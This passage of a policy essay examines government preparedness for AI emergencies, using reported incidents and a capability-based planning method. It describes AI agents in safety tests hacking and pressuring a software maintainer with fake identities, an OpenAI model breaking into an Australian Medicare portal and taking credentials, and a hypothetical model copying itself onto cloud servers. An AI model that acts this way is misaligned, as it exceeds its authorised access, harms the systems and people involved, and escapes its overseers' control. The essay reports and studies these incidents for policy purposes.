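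The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Both of OpenAI's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because researchers had misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules, and had not told the agents which online actions were forbidden.

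The institute described this as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That description is generous, because the test was not designed to detect it. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and said it would ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

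In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which urges anyone testing models with hacking skills to disconnect them from the internet by default. The institute prefers to allow limited access when there is a specific justification, so that tests remain realistic. It could get much of that realism by copying the tools a model needs onto an isolated network. In the institute's own case, an alert volunteer prevented the worst outcome, which supports the scientists' default.

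### Who has left

The institute has had three directors in three years. Ilott moved up in August 2025 to oversee AI policy across the department, including the institute. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to replace him as interim director, and has since returned there. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

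The institute has also lost researchers. David Krueger returned to academia after about six months, and Rumman Chowdhury stepped back within four months of joining. Geoffrey Irving was a bigger loss. In July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the taskforce would ever get someone like him, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, proudly announced that it had hired him. Irving now leads the nonprofit Resolution. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up much higher pay at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", so departures are part of the design. But they damage a permanent body more than they would have damaged the temporary Vaccine Taskforce.

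Some of the institute's leaders have stayed. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in 2023, became chief technology officer and then also the prime minister's AI adviser. She became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office).

In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) saw Beaumont's arrival as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. The institute's later work only partly supports this view. In February 2026 it announced 60 AI alignment projects under a programme with £27 million from the institute and its partners, and it has continued to test whether models would sabotage safety research.

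In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, created another AI taskforce, this time to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, and moved the institute into his own office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* again cites the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. It credits the AI taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, although Bingham chaired it. Burnham's taskforce is closer to what Sunak's government first announced in 2023 than to the institute that grew out of it.

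## Preparing governments for AI emergencies

Someone still has to act if a danger found by testing a model becomes real. Britain plans for emergencies mainly by ranking them by likelihood and impact. This works badly for AI because experts disagree enormously about how soon it will reach particular abilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any with less than a one in 100,000 chance per year. British officials class AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible source of sudden crises.

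In August 2026 the same researchers proposed using capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security. Planners collect a varied set of scenarios, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and prioritise building the abilities that help in most of them. They do not need to estimate how likely any scenario is.

### How the method works

Mengesha's team covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, dangerous concentrations of power, biological crises involving AI, and cyber crises involving AI. For each kind, they used three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe.

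American planners once derived the capabilities they needed from 15 national scenarios. Because 12 of these concerned terrorism, the resulting capabilities were heavily weighted towards dealing with it. The new set of scenarios was meant to avoid a similar problem, but it also has a bias, since it favours severe cases and fits a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

Each capability combines an action and a target, such as containing computing power, and raters judge it against every scenario. The team's paper mentions, for example, an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. In this example, containing computing power means that the government can get a cloud company to switch off the servers. The timeline and ratings below are only an illustration.

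Raters first decide when the government would act. At each stage, they ask whether the scenario has created a need, whether a well-meaning government would know about the need and agree to act, and whether the action would reach its target.

| Time | Situation | Need? | Know and agree? | Reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The model copies itself and nobody notices | Yes | No | No |
| Hour 12 | The developer warns the government but cannot find the copy | Yes | Yes | No |
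| Day 1 | The developer traces the copy to one cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 3 | The copy is still with that company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 5 | More copies are running in several countries | Yes | Yes | Only some |

All three answers are first "yes" on day 1, so the raters judge the capability as if the government used it then.

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable? | Yes | The scenario creates a need for it |
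| Effectiveness (1 to 3) | 3 | Switching off the only copy ends the crisis |
| Necessary? | Yes | The response fails while the servers keep running |
| Side effects (1 to 3) | 2 | Other customers lose their servers too |
| Deployable without preparation? | No | The government has no legal power to order a shutdown |

Raters judge the last test on day 3, later than the others, because the capability loses much of its value by day 5. That gives the government two extra days to improvise, but a legislature would rarely pass a new emergency power so quickly, so the government would have to obtain the power beforehand.

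To turn the ratings into priorities, the government then picks a decision rule and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability passes it. The "no-regret" rule requires a score of at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. Containment passes this rule and a stricter one that requires a 3 for effectiveness, but it fails a rule that allows only the lowest level of side effects.

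### What the pilot found

The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did so without outside experts. The full exercise would need several raters to judge each of the 1,820 pairings of a capability with one of the 28 scenarios. The researchers say expert time limits the method, and they put little weight on their own ranking.

The researchers found that coordination, both among institutions and with other countries, ranked at the top under most decision rules. If that holds up, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept. The researchers suggest choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators, neither of which costs much.

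The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Coordination often helps in a crisis but rarely ends it. Under this rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system.

The scoring method may also overrate coordination. Raters assume that the later steps a capability depends on are already in place, so they rate a coordinating body as if other officials had the tools and legal powers to carry out its decisions. In Britain in early 2020, ministers could meet whenever they wanted, but Public Health England could not trace more than a few hundred cases.

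In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with only the top few on the list might have no workable response. Even if it had all 12 and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28%.

Governments were also less able to improvise in those scenarios. The researchers estimated the gap between what a crisis demanded and what a government could do without preparation at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber crises. These estimates are rough, but adaptability seems weakest in the crises where harm may be irreversible.

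Ranking capabilities without probabilities still requires judgement. Counting every scenario equally has much the same effect as assuming that they are all equally likely and equally bad. In the worked example at the start, that assumption was the most favourable to general capacity. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting. For example, a planner who added ten more cyber scenarios would move cyber capabilities up the list without having learned anything new about the world.

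### Deciding the response in advance

Capability-based planning helps a government decide what to have ready, but not when to use it. If-then commitments address the timing by having a developer or government name a dangerous ability in advance (the "if") and the measures that will follow once tests detect it (the "then"). For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until its safeguards have passed outside testing. Developers and governments don't have to predict when an ability will appear, but they do need to predict which abilities will be dangerous and have a test that detects them.

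Holden Karnofsky proposed such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they were originally meant for countries, but the main adopters have been AI companies, in documents often called frontier safety policies. The companies' thresholds differ a good deal, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Each company also worries about falling behind competitors if it stops alone. Anthropic's February 2026 policy made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that the company could verify.

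Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

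These rules help only if the official who receives the report can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has specified the government's role, which is to check the report, compel a company to act if necessary, and limit the damage.

### China's emergency system

China has gone further than Britain in treating AI as a possible cause of sudden disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

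According to Zhang and colleagues, China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They advise companies to prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly, and review their response afterwards.

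Using an existing law means the government would already have a structure for responding to an AI emergency, even one nobody had imagined. Officials already know the four phases from floods and epidemics, and the wider system assigns responsibilities and lets the government move resources quickly.

Zhang and colleagues find that China's binding rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. Before release, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". The researchers want regulators to also require tests for catastrophic risks and make leading developers maintain frontier safety policies. Companies would set their tests and thresholds in a first phase and run the tests regularly in a second.

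Some Chinese organisations already work this way voluntarily. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Mengesha's team mostly plans how to respond once an emergency has begun. A national list of dangers provides neither resilience nor a response plan by itself, as Britain learned after ranking pandemic influenza first for years.

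### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service run by the agency Services Australia. It retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

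The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's models had also collected data from three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies, though all the data from at least one of them appears to have been public.

The timeline comes mainly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The first call for details and the steps involving the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

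| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and notify the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |
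| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. OpenAI recorded it after 54 days and first told someone in Australia 29 days later. It then took another nine days for the information to get from the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

Detection was therefore the main bottleneck. OpenAI found the breach only because another incident in July, involving the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, led it to review old training and evaluation runs. It had billions of them to search. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed its own agents' misbehaviour within three days, but it was watching only 122 runs. Services Australia also seems to have missed the intrusion, since it learned of it from OpenAI's email.

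The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But the wait did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Meanwhile, the agency did not know that its portal had a flaw others might find.

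OpenAI also had a chance to mention the breach informally. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman had not raised it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company admitted botching its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

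A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of recording it, Australia would have known 26 days earlier. The earlier 54 days of delay would have remained, because a reporting deadline can't start until a company notices the problem.

The government took nine days partly because OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia also had a cyber operations centre that worked around the clock, but nobody there knew about the email. The information took a day and a half to reach the people who could respond quickly.

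After that, officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but that these did not suit a novel incident like this one.

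The breach is weak evidence for putting coordination first. A lead agency chosen in advance might have saved most of the nine days, about a tenth of the total. The pilot suggests that coordination would help in many other crises, but in this one the most time could have been saved inside OpenAI.

### New rules and the people to apply them

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety standards, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that refused independent checks or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to introduce the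 legislation in 2027.

The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. The company also tightened monitoring and network restrictions, including controls to block live internet access.

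OpenAI could have adopted that last measure earlier as an if-then commitment to train a model without open internet access if it can break into computer systems. This might have prevented the breach, but it would also have made it harder for models to learn how to find public information online, which OpenAI wanted them to do.

The planned penalties need careful design because a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has less reason to search its own records, which is how OpenAI discovered the breach. The European code of practice tries to avoid this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Australia is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. It is probably safest to punish concealment and late reporting much more heavily than accidents that companies report promptly.

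The government cannot use its powers against a breach it does not know about, so a lack of authority was not the main obstacle in June. It could become one in a worse case. If an agent were still active, officials might need to make a company stop it within hours, and a fine months later would be little help.

Provision for skilled staff is the least developed part of the plan. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, although it was among the bodies that did not hear about the breach for nine days. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan included the people who will test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The society asked for clear requirements for them.

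As a partial answer, the review recommends that officials explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with leading AI companies. These would give the government people who understand the systems and know whom to call, and would cost less than a large permanent team. But these people may hesitate to criticise a company where they have worked or hope to work. Britain's institute has hired many of its own specialists, but a smaller country may struggle to spend as much.

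A response team would also need regular practice, as RECOVERY's staff do, and small AI incidents are now common enough to provide it.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

In October 2026 officials took several Australian government websites offline for urgent repairs after security researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said a month later that the government should use the same technology "to find vulnerabilities before others do". The government would still have to repair any flaws it found.

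Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in software and report them to its maintainers. The company keeps a public ledger of the results. If a hypothetical ledger listed 200 fixed flaws and another 4,800 that maintainers had been told about but had not yet fixed, 4% of the flaws would be fixed.

Figures like these could understate a project's usefulness, because some reports might be recent and maintainers might have repaired flaws without anyone updating the record. Even if the true number of repairs were three times the recorded number, about seven in eight flaws would remain unrepaired.

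A maintainer who receives a report of a software flaw has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix does not break anything else. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster and can help write fixes, but someone who knows the software still has to take responsibility for the change. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

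If maintainers could repair 20 of these flaws a week, clearing all 4,800 would take more than four and a half years, even with no new reports. If attackers were six months from having an equally capable model, maintainers could repair only about 520 of the flaws before then. Finding flaws faster would lengthen the list without protecting anyone sooner.

The outlook improves if maintainers know which flaws matter most. If attackers could make serious use of only 2% of them, or 96 flaws, maintainers working at the same speed could repair those in five weeks. The number of open reports is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless somebody has sorted them well. Sorting also takes skill, and a mistake could leave a dangerous flaw near the bottom of the list.

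Anthropic's project is still useful, because attackers could find many of the same flaws with similar models. It would be more useful if each report came with a tested repair, leaving maintainers less to do. Anthropic also has an interest in showing how many flaws its models can find, so the number of completed repairs is a better measure of the project's success than the number of discoveries.

The main constraint here is probably a shortage of skilled people, which money can only partly fix. Rapid grants could let volunteers who already know a piece of software spend several months repairing it. But a new engineer may need weeks to learn complicated software, and a government cannot order a volunteer in another country to accept help. A government could get more from a small permanent team that works with maintainers between emergencies, because the maintainers would already trust the team's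 engineers when an urgent repair was needed.
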